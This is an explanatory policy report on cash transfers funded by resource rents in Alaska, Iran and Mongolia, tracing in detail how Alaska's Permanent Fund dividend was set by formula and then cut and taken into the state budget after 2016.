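# Political durability of universal transfers funded by resource rents, and what it implies for AI dividends

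## What resource-funded universal transfers are and how to judge whether they last

A resource-funded universal transfer is a cash payment that a government funds from oil, gas or mineral income and makes to all its residents or citizens, or to everyone in a broad age group such as children, regardless of need. The US state of Alaska has paid one since 1982. Iran began one in December 2010, and Mongolia paid one to children from 2006 and to every citizen from 2010. Supporters expected such payments to be hard for politicians to take away because almost every voter receives one. Proposals in 2026 to pay citizens from the profits or shares of AI companies also raise the question of how long such payments can last.

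### Resource rent and the idea of a dividend

The money comes from resource rent, which is the income from a natural resource that remains after paying for extraction and a normal profit. Suppose a barrel of oil sells for $70. Wages, equipment and transport cost $25, and investors need a normal profit of $10 to match what their money could have earned elsewhere. The remaining $35 is rent. A state with 2 million residents that pumps 100 million barrels a year then has $3.5 billion of rent a year, or $1,750 per resident.

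If the price falls to $50, costs and normal profit still take $35, so rent drops to $15 a barrel and the sum per head to $750. A 29 per cent fall in the price thus cuts the rent by 57 per cent. A payment that comes straight out of rent will therefore swing much more than the oil price in percentage terms.

Published figures for whole countries are cruder than this. According to Our World in Data's *Natural resource rents* (2025), the World Bank subtracts the average unit cost of extraction from the price and multiplies the difference by the quantity extracted. This estimates the total rent a country generates, but governments collect only part of it, through royalties, taxes and ownership of companies. Private firms may keep the rest.

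Segal (2009), in *How Resource Revenues can Halve Global Poverty*, argues for sharing resource rents equally because what remains after companies and workers have been fairly paid owes nothing to anyone's effort, so no individual has a special claim to it. He traces the idea to Thomas Paine, who accepted in his 1790s pamphlet *Agrarian Justice* that private ownership of land might be efficient but held that everyone deserved compensation for losing what had been common property. A universal transfer is a dividend when the government presents it as each person's share of commonly owned wealth. The label has some political importance because people may see a dividend as something they are due as owners, rather than as a benefit the government grants and can withdraw.

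### Three ways to finance a payment

Alaska puts part of its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned pool of financial investments, and pays a dividend from the fund's earnings under a formula. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. Alaska set up the fund in the mid-1970s and paid the first dividend in 1982, according to *Oil to Cash* (Moss, 2011). Because the dividend comes from investment earnings, it depends less on this year's oil price and can in principle continue after the oil runs out. But the fund takes a long time to build. If the imaginary state above saved a quarter of its $3.5 billion and earned 5 per cent on it, the first year's earnings would come to about $22 a head, against $1,750 if it handed out the full amount. Even after decades of saving, Alaska's dividend has remained modest. *Sharing the Wealth* (Gupta, Segura-Ubiergo and Flores, 2014)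 puts it at 3 to 6 per cent of income per person.

Iran funded its transfers by raising domestic prices. For years the government had sold fuel at home for a fraction of its export price. In December 2010 it raised those prices steeply and paid households cash in return. Guillaume, Zytek and Farzin (2011), in *Iran*, give a worked example for gasoline alone. The price rises from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre, and daily consumption falls from 66 million litres to 54 million. Drivers pay about 55 trillion rials more over a year, and the fuel they no longer burn brings in another 26 trillion as extra exports or avoided imports. Divided among 75 million people, the total is roughly 1.08 million rials each a year, or $108 at the exchange rate of the time. The actual reform covered many more products, and the payments were larger. Karshenas and Tabatabai (2018), in *On Iran's universal cash subsidies*,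 report a monthly payment of 455,000 rials per person, which for a household of average size came to two thirds of the minimum wage.

Mongolia used both current and expected mining revenue. In 2006 it introduced a windfall tax on mining profits and put the proceeds into a new fund, part of which was for children and families. In November 2009 parliament created a second fund to pay every citizen. *Resources-to-Cash* (Yeung and Howes, 2015) places that decision just after the government signed an investment agreement for Oyu Tolgoi, a huge, still unmined copper deposit.

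| Scheme | Start | Funding | First amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska | 1982 | Earnings of a savings fund built from oil revenue | $1,000 a person for the year |
| Iran | December 2010 | Higher domestic prices for fuel and other subsidised goods | 800,000 rials a person (about $80) deposited in advance, then 455,000 rials (about $45) a month |
| Mongolia, children | July 2006 | Mining revenue, including a windfall profits tax | 3,000 tugriks (about $2.50) a child each month |
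| Mongolia, all citizens | February 2010 | Current and expected mining revenue | 120,000 tugriks (about $89) a person for 2010 |

### Whether Iran belongs on the list

Some researchers would leave Iran out of that table. Yeung and Howes define a resources-to-cash scheme as one that explicitly bases cash transfers on resource revenue. They find no such stated link in Iran, and conclude that Mongolia is perhaps the only developing country to have tried the idea. IMF staff, who studied the question for countries with new oil discoveries, counted only Alaska (IMF 2014).

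Others see the Iranian payments as much more similar to resource dividends like Alaska's. Guillaume and colleagues call them "energy dividend transfers". Green (2010), in *How to halve world poverty*, mentioned the Iranian plan alongside Alaska's dividend a month before it started, and Tabatabai (2012), in *From Price Subsidies to Basic Income*, analysed it for the book *Exporting the Alaska Model*.

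They argue that the old subsidy was already a transfer of oil rent. In the gasoline example, a litre worth 7,000 rials abroad sold for 1,000 at home, which roughly covered the cost of production. The other 6,000 rials was rent, which the government gave to whoever burned the litre. People with large cars got a lot of it, while people without cars got almost none. Gupta and colleagues note that such subsidies cost about 8½ per cent of GDP across the Middle East and North Africa, and that the public defends them because it sees no other way to benefit from the oil. On this view, Iran's reform changed how the government distributed the rent. *Inequality and Energy Subsidies Reform* (Mokhtari and Ghoddusi, 2024) estimates that universal cash replaced more than $40 billion a year of energy subsidies.

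The arithmetic is persuasive but needs some qualification. Iran imported part of its gasoline, so subsidizing those litres was ordinary spending, and the reform also raised the prices of some goods other than energy. The method requires higher fuel prices but not oil. *A big idea*, from BIEN, an international network of basic income researchers and advocates, quotes the philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who pointed out that a country without oil could copy Iran by charging more for fuel and returning the proceeds.

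Still, most of the money for Iran's transfer came from the country's own oil and gas, which is enough to include it as a universal transfer funded by rent. It is a weaker example of a dividend. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad had won office in 2005 on a promise, as Nikou and Glenn recall, to bring oil wealth to the dinner table, but the payment was compensation for higher fuel prices. It was also a flat sum in rials that did not vary with Iran's oil income.

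### The argument for turning oil into cash

Yeung and Howes credit the economists Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian, who wrote about Nigeria in 2003, with one of the first proposals to distribute oil revenue directly to citizens. The proposal started from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries that depend on resource exports to suffer slow growth, corruption and bad government. Moss's political explanation for the curse is that a government funded by oil does not need its people's taxes, and people who pay no taxes have little leverage to demand decent schools or honest officials. According to the IMF's summary, Sala-i-Martin and Subramanian argued that Nigerians would be better off if they received all the oil revenue and the state had to ask them for some of it back.

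Part of the attraction is that officials cannot steal or misdirect money they never control. Moss cites surveys that tracked public spending from the treasury to its destination. In Uganda in the 1990s, 87 per cent of non-wage education spending disappeared before it reached the schools. In Ghana the losses were around 50 per cent in education and 80 per cent in health. By contrast, he calculates that a million fraudulent claimants would waste only about 4 per cent of the money in a Ghanaian cash scheme. The comparison slightly favours cash because it sets measured losses against one that Moss assumed, but the gap is wide enough that a fairly large error would not close it.

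Payments are also supposed to encourage people to watch how the government handles the revenue. Segal proposes that an independent agency publish the revenue and the number of citizens, so that anyone could calculate whether they had received the right amount. Moss, Lambert and Majerowicz (2015), in *Oil to Cash*, suggest printing the calculation on a card. For example, if a country of 10 million people receives $1 billion and splits it equally between the public budget and its citizens, each citizen gets $50. A 20 per cent tax then leaves each person $40 and returns $100 million to the government. Moss and colleagues consider the tax central to the plan, despite the extra administration, because people who have paid a tax have a reason to ask what became of it.

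Moss's argument implies that households will defend a universal payment and the fund behind it, because every household loses when a government raids the money. Chad promised the World Bank that it would put most of its oil revenue into development in return for help with an oil pipeline. Once the pipeline was built, Chad repaid its loans, and parliament rescinded the law containing that promise. Moss blamed the lack of any influential group of Chadians with a stake in the arrangement. He thought Alaska's whole population was such a group, and he quoted a 2002 assessment that most politicians there regarded any threat to the dividend as "political suicide".

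Segal was mainly interested in poverty. An equal payment matters most to the poorest, so even modest rents can reduce poverty substantially. In India, where he put rents at 4.2 per cent of GDP, a payment of $2.60 a month would have cut extreme poverty from 42 to 20 per cent of the population. If every developing country had distributed its rents this way in 2005, the number of people below the dollar-a-day line would have fallen from 1.33 billion to 600 million, or to 741 million if governments had recovered the lost revenue through a tax proportional to income. These are mechanical estimates, made by adding the payment to people's incomes and counting who crossed the line. Using other years and assumptions, Segal (2011), in *Resource Rents, Redistribution, and Halving Global Poverty*, found reductions of 27 to 66 per cent.

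Segal also asked why a government would give up easy money. He answered that an opposition party might decide that promising the dividend would win votes, and that it would rather govern without the oil money than stay out of office. This plausibly explains how such a scheme starts, but the promise that wins the election may not match the revenue.

### What the critics doubted

Gupta and two fellow IMF economists thought the claim that dividends improve institutions went well beyond the evidence. A corrupt government is unlikely to accept a reform that would stop its corruption, they argued, and if it did, the same officials might well run the payment system. Alaska already had strong budget controls when it began paying dividends, so its good institutions may explain the dividend's success rather than result from it.

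They also worried about what the state could no longer buy. Their example is Ghana, where resource revenue is about 5 per cent of GDP and the poorest tenth of the population receives 2 per cent of GDP. Sharing the revenue equally would give that tenth another 0.5 per cent of GDP, raising its income by a quarter. But the money would come out of the budget for clinics and schools, on which poor people depend more than others do. Proponents can answer that the government could tax some of it back, but the IMF doubted that countries with weak tax systems could recover much.

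Gupta and colleagues concluded in 2014 that large-scale distribution "has not been tested anywhere in the world". In terms of size, this is true only if Iran is left out. Iran's transfers were large, equal to 28 per cent of median spending per person in the fiscal year 2011, according to the Economic Research Forum's *From energy subsidies to universal basic income*. The conclusion holds up better for the institutional part of the plan, which was to tax the payments and so rebuild the bond between taxpayer and state. Yeung and Howes observe that neither Alaska nor Mongolia taxed its payments, so this part was not tested in either place. The schemes in Alaska, Mongolia and Iran did test the narrower claim that a payment to everyone will keep its political support.

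### Four measures of durability

The simplest measure of durability is whether the payments continue. That is not enough on its own, because a government can keep making payments for decades while they lose nearly all their value.

The real value of a payment is what it can buy, calculated by dividing the money amount by the price level. If a government fixes a payment at 100 and prices rise by 20 per cent a year, then after five years the payment buys what 40 bought at the start. This loss, called inflation erosion, can happen without a government announcement or a parliamentary vote. Indexation, which raises the payment automatically in line with prices, would prevent it, but the cost would grow with inflation even if resource revenue did not.

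Coverage is the share of a scheme's originally intended recipients who receive the payment. It falls when a government turns to targeting, which limits the payment to people it judges to need it, or when registration rules keep people out. Mongolia's 2006 payment was for all children, so leaving out adults did not reduce its coverage.

The remaining measure is whether the government follows its own stated rule. In the imaginary oil state, a rule of equal shares in the rent gives each person $1,750 when oil sells for $70 and $750 when it sells for $50. The drop to $750 is painful for residents, but it follows the rule. If the government pays only $750 when oil sells for $70 and moves the other $1,000 per person into its general budget, it has broken the rule. This is fiscal capture, which means diverting money meant for individual payments into the general budget. It can happen even in a year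 when the payment rises, so the size of the payment is not enough to detect it.

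## How Alaska's savings fund produced a yearly dividend

Alaska used a formula in state law to calculate its dividend every year from 1983 to 2015. The money came from the investments of a fund that voters created in 1976, a year before the pipeline from the state's largest oilfield opened.

Alaska's Prudhoe Bay oilfield lies under state-owned land on the Arctic coast. In 1969 the state's budget was $124 million. In fiscal year 1981 the state collected $3.7 billion from petroleum, or about $13,600 for each adult, according to *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on the dividend.

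### The 1976 amendment

Alaska had already spent one windfall, the $900 million it received around 1970 for leases at Prudhoe Bay. In his posthumous memoir, *Diapering the Devil*, Hammond (2012) recalls that he and a handful of other legislators wanted to invest at least half of it. The majority spent it all, much of it on grants to local governments. The grants lowered local taxes but left little that voters could see, and many concluded that the state had "blown" the money.

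Jay Hammond became governor in 1974. When the legislature passed an ordinary law creating a permanent fund, he vetoed it because he feared that interest groups would soon get at the money. He wanted the fund in the constitution so that nobody could spend the principal without a public vote. Voters approved the amendment by 75,588 to 38,518, according to *Establishment of the Alaska Permanent Fund*.

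The amendment requires the state to put at least 25 per cent of its mineral royalties, lease payments and similar receipts into the fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income. That income goes to the general fund, the state's main account for ordinary spending, unless the legislature passes a law that says otherwise.

The 25 per cent requirement does not apply to production taxes, which Hammond put at roughly half of oil income, so only about an eighth of the total had to be saved. In his memoir he complains that he had asked for 50 per cent with those taxes included. But the resolution he sent to the legislature in 1976 asked for 10 per cent of that wider base, according to a footnote in the Alaska Supreme Court's 2017 decision in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska*. On his own estimate of the tax share, the legislature's version saved slightly more than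 his resolution would have.

The amendment did not mention a dividend. Two House committee chairs listed one among the possible uses of the income, but Hammond told Alaskans in a newspaper column just before the vote that the legislature would be able to spend it on general purposes. Cole's *Bull feathers, Jay Hammond and the purpose of the Permanent Fund* quotes him defending the fund that year as savings for "rainy days", and notes that his statements about its purpose were not always consistent.

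### Why Hammond wanted a dividend

Hammond had the idea before Alaska had much oil money. In the 1960s he managed Bristol Bay Borough, a poor district with a rich salmon fishery, where 97 per cent of the pay from fishing went to non-residents. He proposed a 3 per cent tax on the catch to fund an investment account that would pay dividends to residents. Voters rejected the tax twice, then accepted it when he replaced the dividends with an offer to abolish residential property tax. Almost all the new revenue went to local government.

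As governor, Hammond persuaded the legislature to raise the tax on natural gas by pairing the increase with a $150 credit against each person's state income tax. He later found that almost nobody remembered the credit, so he decided that any future dividend should reach people as a cheque.

He wanted a dividend mainly to protect the fund. He expected payments to create a "militant ring of dividend recipients" who would resist any use of the fund that threatened their money. He also wanted to "pit collective greed against selective greed". Well-connected Alaskans were already getting oil money through favours such as cheap state loans. In one year, he says, the state lost more on subsidized loans to 6 per cent of the population than it paid everyone in dividends.

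Cliff Groh, the legislative assistant who worked most on the 1982 dividend bill, lists five arguments for the dividend in *What were the original arguments for the Permanent Fund dividend?* (2019). The first is the same political argument, that recipients would want the fund to grow because a bigger fund would pay a bigger dividend. Supporters also argued that Alaskans had a right to use part of their oil wealth themselves, and that a flat payment was fairer than the alternatives. Some legislators found talk of ownership too controversial, and they left it out of the 1982 law.

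The public showed little demand for Hammond's plan, which met "derision or a massive yawn" when he promoted it around the state. Most legislators opposed it. He got the dividend bill out of committee by threatening to call a special session and to strike his opponents' favourite projects from the budget. The dividend became popular only after the governor had forced it through, whereas Segal expected politicians to adopt dividends because promising them would win votes.

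### The first plan and *Zobel v. Williams*

The 1980 law gave each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959, so someone who had lived there since statehood would get $1,050. Hammond thought of residents as shareholders who earned another share each year. He also expected the small payment to newcomers to discourage people from moving to Alaska for the money.

Ron and Penny Zobel, who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, arguing that the plan denied newcomers equal protection. The state defended it as a way to persuade people to stay, encourage careful management of the fund and reward residents for past contributions. On the second point, state lawyers argued that residents would press for quick returns from riskier investments if they expected to share the income equally with a much larger future population.

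On 14 June 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the plan, with one justice dissenting. Neither of the first two aims could justify extra money for residence during the 21 years before the law existed, since a payment in 1980 could not affect where anyone had lived in 1965. The court held that rewarding past contributions was not a legitimate purpose. If it were, a state could set university fees or even taxes by length of residence. The justices did not decide whether Alaska could count years of residence from 1980 onwards.

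Eleven days before the ruling, according to Groh, the legislature passed a backup bill in case the state lost. The bill, the Alaska Legislature's *An Act Providing for permanent fund dividends* (1982), contained different sections for different rulings, and the one that took effect gave an equal dividend to every eligible resident, including children. Applicants needed six months' residence, which the state later lengthened to a full calendar year. Hammond was so disappointed that he considered a veto, but he signed because he thought even equal dividends would protect the fund. He later conceded that the Zobels had probably made it safer by adding so many recipients. Alaska had about 270,000 adults in 1980, and it made 471,000 payments in 1982.

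The Act set the 1982 payment at $1,000 to replace the 1979 to 1981 dividends that the lawsuit had delayed. Matheson notes in an analysis of the Permanent Fund's finances that the legislature paid for it from the state's general fund, not the Permanent Fund's earnings. The formula first determined the dividend in 1983, at $386.

### From royalty to cheque

The state first deposits royalties into the fund's principal. The legislature requires 50 per cent of royalties from most leases issued since the end of 1979, more than the constitutional minimum. It also made voluntary deposits while oil money was plentiful, totalling $2.7 billion between fiscal years 1981 and 1985, according to the Legislative Finance Division (2021).

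The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation, a state body, invests the money. Interest, company dividends and profits from asset sales go into the earnings reserve, a separate account that the legislature can spend from by an ordinary vote. A rise in a share's price does not count as income for the dividend until the corporation sells the share.

The corporation then adds some of the income to the principal to offset inflation. It calculates the amount by multiplying the principal by the percentage change in the average US consumer price index between the two previous calendar years. With a principal of $40 billion and inflation of 2 per cent, it transfers $800 million. The Anchorage Daily News (2015) credits this 1982 rule largely to the banker Elmer Rasmuson and the former state senator Arliss Sturgulewski, and considers it as important as the creation of the fund. The rule adjusts only the principal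 for inflation, not the dividend, although a larger principal should earn more for future dividends.

The Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.140. Income* (2018) contains the first part of the dividend formula. The income available for distribution is 21 per cent of the fund's total net income over the last five fiscal years. This is slightly more than one average year's income, which would be 20 per cent of the five-year total. Until 1986 the law used the word "average", which, read literally, would have produced a sum one fifth as large. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to the income of the Alaska permanent fund* (1986) deleted the word.

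Half of that amount goes to dividends, under the Alaska Statutes' *Sec. 37.13.145. Disposition of income* (2018). The state deducts some costs, such as late payments for earlier years, and divides the rest by the number of eligible residents. Leaving those deductions aside, suppose the fund earned $20 billion over five years and 600,000 people qualified:

- $20 billion × 21 per cent = $4.2 billion available for distribution
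- $4.2 billion × 50 per cent = $2.1 billion for dividends
- $2.1 billion ÷ 600,000 = $3,500 each

Basing the dividend on a five-year total makes it steadier than the fund's income. Suppose the $20 billion came in equal amounts of $4 billion a year. If the fund then earned nothing for a year, the five-year total would fall to $16 billion and the dividend to $2,800, a drop of one fifth. The amount available for distribution is also capped at the latest year's net income plus the balance of the earnings reserve, so a run of bad years could cut the payment further.

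The oil price affects the dividend only slowly, through the size of the deposits into the fund. In 2015 the state ran a budget deficit but still paid its largest nominal dividend up to then, because the fund's investments had done well.

### What Alaskans received

The amounts below come from the Alaska Department of Revenue's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments*. The last column shows them in 2015 dollars, adjusted using the annual US consumer price index and rounded to the nearest $10.

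| Year | Dividend | In 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | $2,460 |
| 1983 | $386 | $920 |
| 1990 | $953 | $1,730 |
| 1995 | $990 | $1,540 |
| 2000 | $1,964 | $2,700 |
| 2005 | $846 | $1,030 |
| 2008 | $2,069 | $2,280 |
| 2012 | $878 | $910 |
| 2015 | $2,072 | $2,070 |

The dividend's real value more than doubled between 1983, the first year of the formula, and 2015. Comparing 2015 with 1982 suggests a loss of about 16 per cent, but the 1982 payment stood in for three years of dividends. The rise after 1983 was uneven. The 2012 dividend was worth about as much after inflation as the one in 1983, and the 2015 dividend, a record in nominal terms, was only the seventh highest after inflation, as the Anchorage Daily News noted.

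A bad year also holds down the dividend until it drops out of the formula's five-year total. The fund's value plunged in the financial crisis, and the dividend fell from $2,069 in 2008 to $878 in 2012 and was still only $900 in 2013. It jumped to $1,884 in 2014, when fiscal year 2009 dropped out of the total. The state also gave people who received the 2008 dividend a $1,200 "resource rebate" (KNOM, *Alaska's 2015 PFD is $2,072*, 2015). The rebate was separate from the dividend formula.

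Coverage stayed high, and in 2015 the state made 641,561 payments, equal to 87 per cent of its population. Newcomers could not qualify until they had completed a calendar year of residence, and some other residents did not apply.

### Why the state kept to the formula

Through most of this period the government did not need the dividend money. Petroleum provided 89 per cent of state revenue in 1981. The legislature abolished the income tax in 1980, and Alaska had no state sales tax. As long as oil revenue paid for schools, roads and salaries, legislators had little reason to anger almost every voter by cutting the dividend.

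Hammond gave more of the credit to the recipients. The formula sends half of the distributable income to dividends, and the legislature was free to spend the other half. Hammond said it had never done so, because people feared that any such spending would reduce their dividends. His successor, Bill Sheffield, opposed the dividend and came within one vote of abolishing it before he changed his mind. In 1999, voters also refused to let the state use fund earnings for its budget.

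Hammond's best evidence is the Constitutional Budget Reserve, a separate account for money that oil companies paid to settle disputes with the state. The legislature was supposed to repay whatever it took out, but when Hammond wrote, it had repaid nothing, and the balance had fallen from several billion dollars to about $2 billion. He concluded that politicians drain a fund when no dividend recipients are watching it.

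This supports his argument, but the reserve also helped the dividend by covering budget gaps of several hundred million dollars a year, which let legislators put off choosing between dividends, services and taxes. We therefore can't tell from the good years whether recipients' influence protected the dividend or the state simply had enough money. KCAW (2012) reported that Groh himself conceded that the dividend was a policy for times of plenty.

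Alaska's constitution protected the fund's principal but not the dividend, so recipients had much less legal protection than the long run of payments suggested. Hammond had wanted to include a dividend in the 1976 amendment but gave up because the legislature would not have passed it. In the late 1990s he backed a proposal to require a public vote before any cut. Its supporters pointed out, in a statement among the Alaska Legislature's papers, that a simple majority with the governor's support could reduce or eliminate the dividend. Legislators also considered a constitutional guarantee, but neither proposal became part of the constitution.

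From 1982, the legislature voted each year to approve the dividend money, in case an automatic transfer was unconstitutional. Alaska's constitution generally forbids earmarking, and state lawyers disagreed over whether the 1976 amendment had made an exception for the fund's income. In 2017, after the governor had vetoed about half of the 2016 dividend, the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the exception covered only deposits into the fund, and that the dividend had to compete for funding each year like any other state programme.

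## How the state budget took over Alaska's dividend

When oil revenue fell after 2014, Alaska's government needed the money that the dividend formula assigned to residents. Governor Bill Walker halved the dividend in 2016, and in 2018 the legislature began paying for public services out of the Permanent Fund's earnings. By 2026 the dividend equalled about 17 per cent of what the state drew from the fund.

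### The 2016 veto

ITEP, a US tax research institute, points out that Alaska had no personal income tax or statewide sales tax to fall back on. Legislators first turned to savings. *Short-Run Economic Impacts of Alaska Fiscal Options* (Knapp, Berman and Guettabi, 2016) reports that the state had cut some spending but covered its deficits mainly with billions of dollars from the Constitutional Budget Reserve and other accounts.

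The legislature still followed the formula in May 2016 and approved about $1.362 billion for dividends. In June Walker cut this to $695.65 million with his line-item veto, which lets a governor strike or reduce individual sums in a budget. Legislators could have restored the money with a three-quarters vote, but they met in July and did not vote on it. Each eligible resident received $1,022 instead of a little over $2,000.

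The 2016 veto broke the state's payout rule and left about $666 million in the earnings reserve for the legislature to spend later. But the state did not begin using the fund's earnings to pay for public services until 2018.

### The reasoning in *Wielechowski v. State*

State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. They argued that the dividend law moved money out of the earnings reserve automatically. If so, the legislature did not have to approve the transfer each year, and the governor had nothing to veto.

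The obstacle was the constitution's ban on earmarking. The delegates who wrote it considered earmarking "a fiscal evil" because it takes spending decisions away from each year's legislature and governor. The 1976 amendment made an exception "as provided in section 15", the new section that created the Permanent Fund. Its first sentence puts part of the state's mineral income into the fund, and its second sends the fund's own income to the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". Wielechowski read those last words as permission to earmark the fund's income by ordinary law, as he thought the dividend formula did.

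The Alaska Supreme Court rejected Wielechowski's reading in August 2017. It took "provided" to mean "supplied". The first sentence supplies an earmark because it names both the revenue and where it must go. The second only allows the legislature to put the income somewhere other than the general fund, as it did when it created the earnings reserve. Under his reading, legislators could have earmarked the fund's income for any purpose indefinitely, and the exception would have defeated the rule.

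The judges also asked what people had understood in 1976. Wielechowski's best evidence was the report by the House committee chairs, which mentioned a dividend but also promised future legislatures "maximum flexibility". The court found no legislator who had talked about earmarking the income, and nothing in the ballot text or the newspapers that would have told voters about it. It thought such a large change would have caused some public discussion. This is an argument from silence, but a reasonable one, because the promised flexibility is as compatible with deciding on a dividend every year as it is with earmarking.

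After the ruling, only a constitutional amendment could guarantee the Permanent Fund dividend (PFD). The ruling also left the dividend easier to cut than to raise, because either chamber can refuse a higher figure, and the governor can reduce the amount but not increase it. Walker's successor, Mike Dunleavy, asked for a dividend in line with the formula in every budget he proposed. Legislators approved far less each time, according to KYUK's *Best solution to Alaska’s PFD ‘gorilla’ is to end the program* (2026).

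### One draw for services and dividends

By 2018 the state was spending $2.4 billion a year more than it collected, and the Constitutional Budget Reserve was running low. On 8 May the legislature passed Senate Bill 26, which created a percent-of-market-value draw that lets the state take a fixed share of the Permanent Fund's average value over several years. The Alaska Legislature's *Conference CS for Senate Bill No. 26* (2018) set the share at 5.25 per cent, falling to 5 per cent in July 2021. Because the average covers only the first five of the previous six fiscal years, legislators know well in advance how much they will have. The draw for fiscal year 2027, which began in July 2026, is $4.0 billion, or 5 per cent of an average value of about $80 billion.

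The law capped the combined total of dividends and general spending at the amount of the draw. It did not divide the money between them, and it left the old dividend formula on the books. Representative Neal Foster said the split would be "left to future legislatures to determine", KTOO reported at the time. The Alaska Department of Law (2018) told Walker that the new limits, including the cap, could guide later legislatures but not bind them, because the court had made all spending of the fund's income subject to yearly approval.

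Before fiscal year 2019, money for the dividend went from the earnings reserve into a separate dividend fund. Since then it has gone into the general fund, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Fund Financial History & Projections* (2023). Legislators now take the dividend out of the account that also pays for schools and police.

The first draw came to $2.7 billion. The Juneau Empire (2018) reported that $1.7 billion of it went towards the deficit and $1 billion, or 37 per cent, to dividends. The draw soon became the state's largest source of money for general use. In fiscal year 2025 it supplied about $3.66 billion of $6.26 billion in unrestricted revenue, or 58 per cent, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *UGF Short Fiscal Summary* (2025).

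The dividend can grow faster than the draw that pays for it. The formula counts only realised income, so a few good years of asset sales can raise the dividend quickly, while the draw follows the average market value, which moves more slowly. Alaska Landmine's *Latest Permanent Fund projections show statutory PFD would consume over 80%* projected that a full dividend in fiscal year 2022 would take 82 per cent of the draw. That would have left $559 million for services and a deficit of around $2 billion.

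### What residents received

The table shows what the state paid each year and, for selected years, what the formula would have paid. Payments up to 2024 come from the Alaska Department of Revenue. The formula amount for 2019 is an estimate by Brad Keithley, who writes about the state budget and is a critic of the cuts. The formula amounts for 2021 and 2022 are Alaska Landmine's projected totals divided by the number of people paid. They are slightly too high because this calculation ignores the formula's deductions. Alaska Landmine's own figure for 2021 was about $3,500.

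| Year | Formula dividend | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | a little over $2,000 | $1,022 |
| 2017 | | $1,100 |
| 2018 | | $1,600 |
| 2019 | about $2,910 | $1,606 |
| 2020 | | $992 |
| 2021 | about $3,900 | $1,114 |
| 2022 | about $4,300 | $3,284, including energy relief |
| 2023 | | $1,312 |
| 2024 | | $1,702, including energy relief |
| 2025 | about $3,900 | $1,000 |
| 2026 | about $3,800 | $1,000, plus $200 energy relief |

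Nearly everyone who received a dividend before the cuts still got one. The state paid dividends to 84 per cent of its population in 2024, compared with 87 per cent in 2015.

The $1,000 dividend paid in 2025 was the lowest yet after inflation. The previous low, $331 in 1984, would be about $1,030 in 2025 prices. Dunleavy had asked for about $3,900 in a budget with a $2.1 billion deficit, which he proposed to cover from the Constitutional Budget Reserve. The reserve held only $2.8 billion, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Senate committee drops proposed 2025 PFD to $1,000 per recipient* (2025). The Senate committee first proposed $1,400, then cut it to $1,000, which saved $265 million. The final budget had a surplus of about $55 million, according to Alaska Public Media's *Alaska Legislature finalizes $1,000 PFD; vote expected as soon as Tuesday* (2025), so even $100 more per person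 would have eliminated it.

In February 2026 the House Finance Committee began with a draft budget that contained no dividend. The House had started this way in five of the previous eight years, according to KMXT's *The Alaska House’s draft budget has no PFD. Here’s what that means* (2026). Representative Andy Josephson, who led the House's work on the budget, said there would be a dividend, but that starting from zero was "more honest" than naming a figure that might mislead people.

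The committee later added about $3,800 a person, provided that three quarters of legislators agreed to take nearly $1.5 billion from savings. Three Republicans from the minority then helped the majority remove that addition, and the House settled on $1,500, as KTOO's *Alaska House passes budget with $1,500 Permanent Fund dividend* (2026) describes. The Senate cut the dividend to $1,000.

The war in Iran pushed the price of Alaskan oil from an average of $67 a barrel to well over $100. Legislators used part of the windfall for a $200 energy relief payment and kept most of it for schools, infrastructure and other programmes, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

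Legislators could have chosen to pay a larger dividend in 2026, but they could not have paid the full formula from the windfall alone. The Alaska Legislative Finance Division's *Transaction Change Detail* (2026) puts the enacted dividend at $674.1 million and the governor's formula dividend at $2,365.9 million, a difference of about $1.7 billion. University of Alaska economists estimate that each extra dollar on the oil price brings the state about $34 million a year. At that rate, the price would have had to stay $50 a barrel higher for a full year to cover the difference.

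The enacted dividend of $674.1 million equals about 17 per cent of the $4.0 billion draw, and the formula dividend would have equalled 59 per cent. The draw mixes with oil revenue and other income in the general fund, so these percentages compare amounts and do not show how much of the draw paid for dividends. They exclude the $200 of energy relief, which came from the previous fiscal year's oil revenue.

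### The fund grew while inflation protection lapsed

Dividends shrank while the Permanent Fund was doing well. Its audited balance was $91.9 billion on 30 June 2026, after a return of 12.42 per cent for the year (APFC, 2026).

For fiscal years 2025 and 2026, the legislature did not approve the transfer from the earnings reserve that protects the fund's principal from inflation. The fund was worth $85.1 billion in fiscal year 2025, according to the accounts of the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation (APFC), and the 2026 transfer would have been about $1.5 billion. The money stayed in the fund's earnings reserve, where legislators can still spend it. The budget for fiscal year 2027 includes $1.491 billion for inflation-proofing. The 2018 law ranks this transfer after both the dividend and general spending.

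### Who loses most from a smaller dividend

A dividend cut takes the same number of dollars from every recipient, including children. Watson, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Impacts of Alaska Fiscal Options*, calculate that a cut of $159 a person saves the state $100 million. A family of four loses $636, which is 2.1 per cent of a $30,000 income but 0.3 per cent of a $200,000 income.

Watson and colleagues, economists at the University of Alaska's Institute of Social and Economic Research (ISER), compared eleven ways of reducing the deficit by $100 million each. For the options that affect household income, they used census and tax data to estimate how much people at different income levels would lose. They then put those losses into a commercial model of the economy to estimate how many jobs would disappear as people spent less. The dividend cut was the most regressive of these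 options: it took the largest share of income from the poorest households. An income tax set at 10 per cent of each household's federal tax bill was the most progressive. Sales taxes, a flat income tax and a property tax fell in between.

The short-run estimates below come from the summary by ISER (2026). Income here means wages, benefits and dividends, minus payments to government.

| Way of saving or raising $100 million | Jobs lost | Income lost |
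|---|---|---|
| Dividend cut | 375 | $111 million |
| Property tax | 365 | $110 million |
| Sales tax with few exemptions | 313 | $96 million |
| Flat income tax | 309 | $100 million |
| Progressive income tax | 291 | $102 million |
| Sales tax with more exemptions | 290 | $92 million |
| Broad cut in state spending | 1,076 | $112 million |

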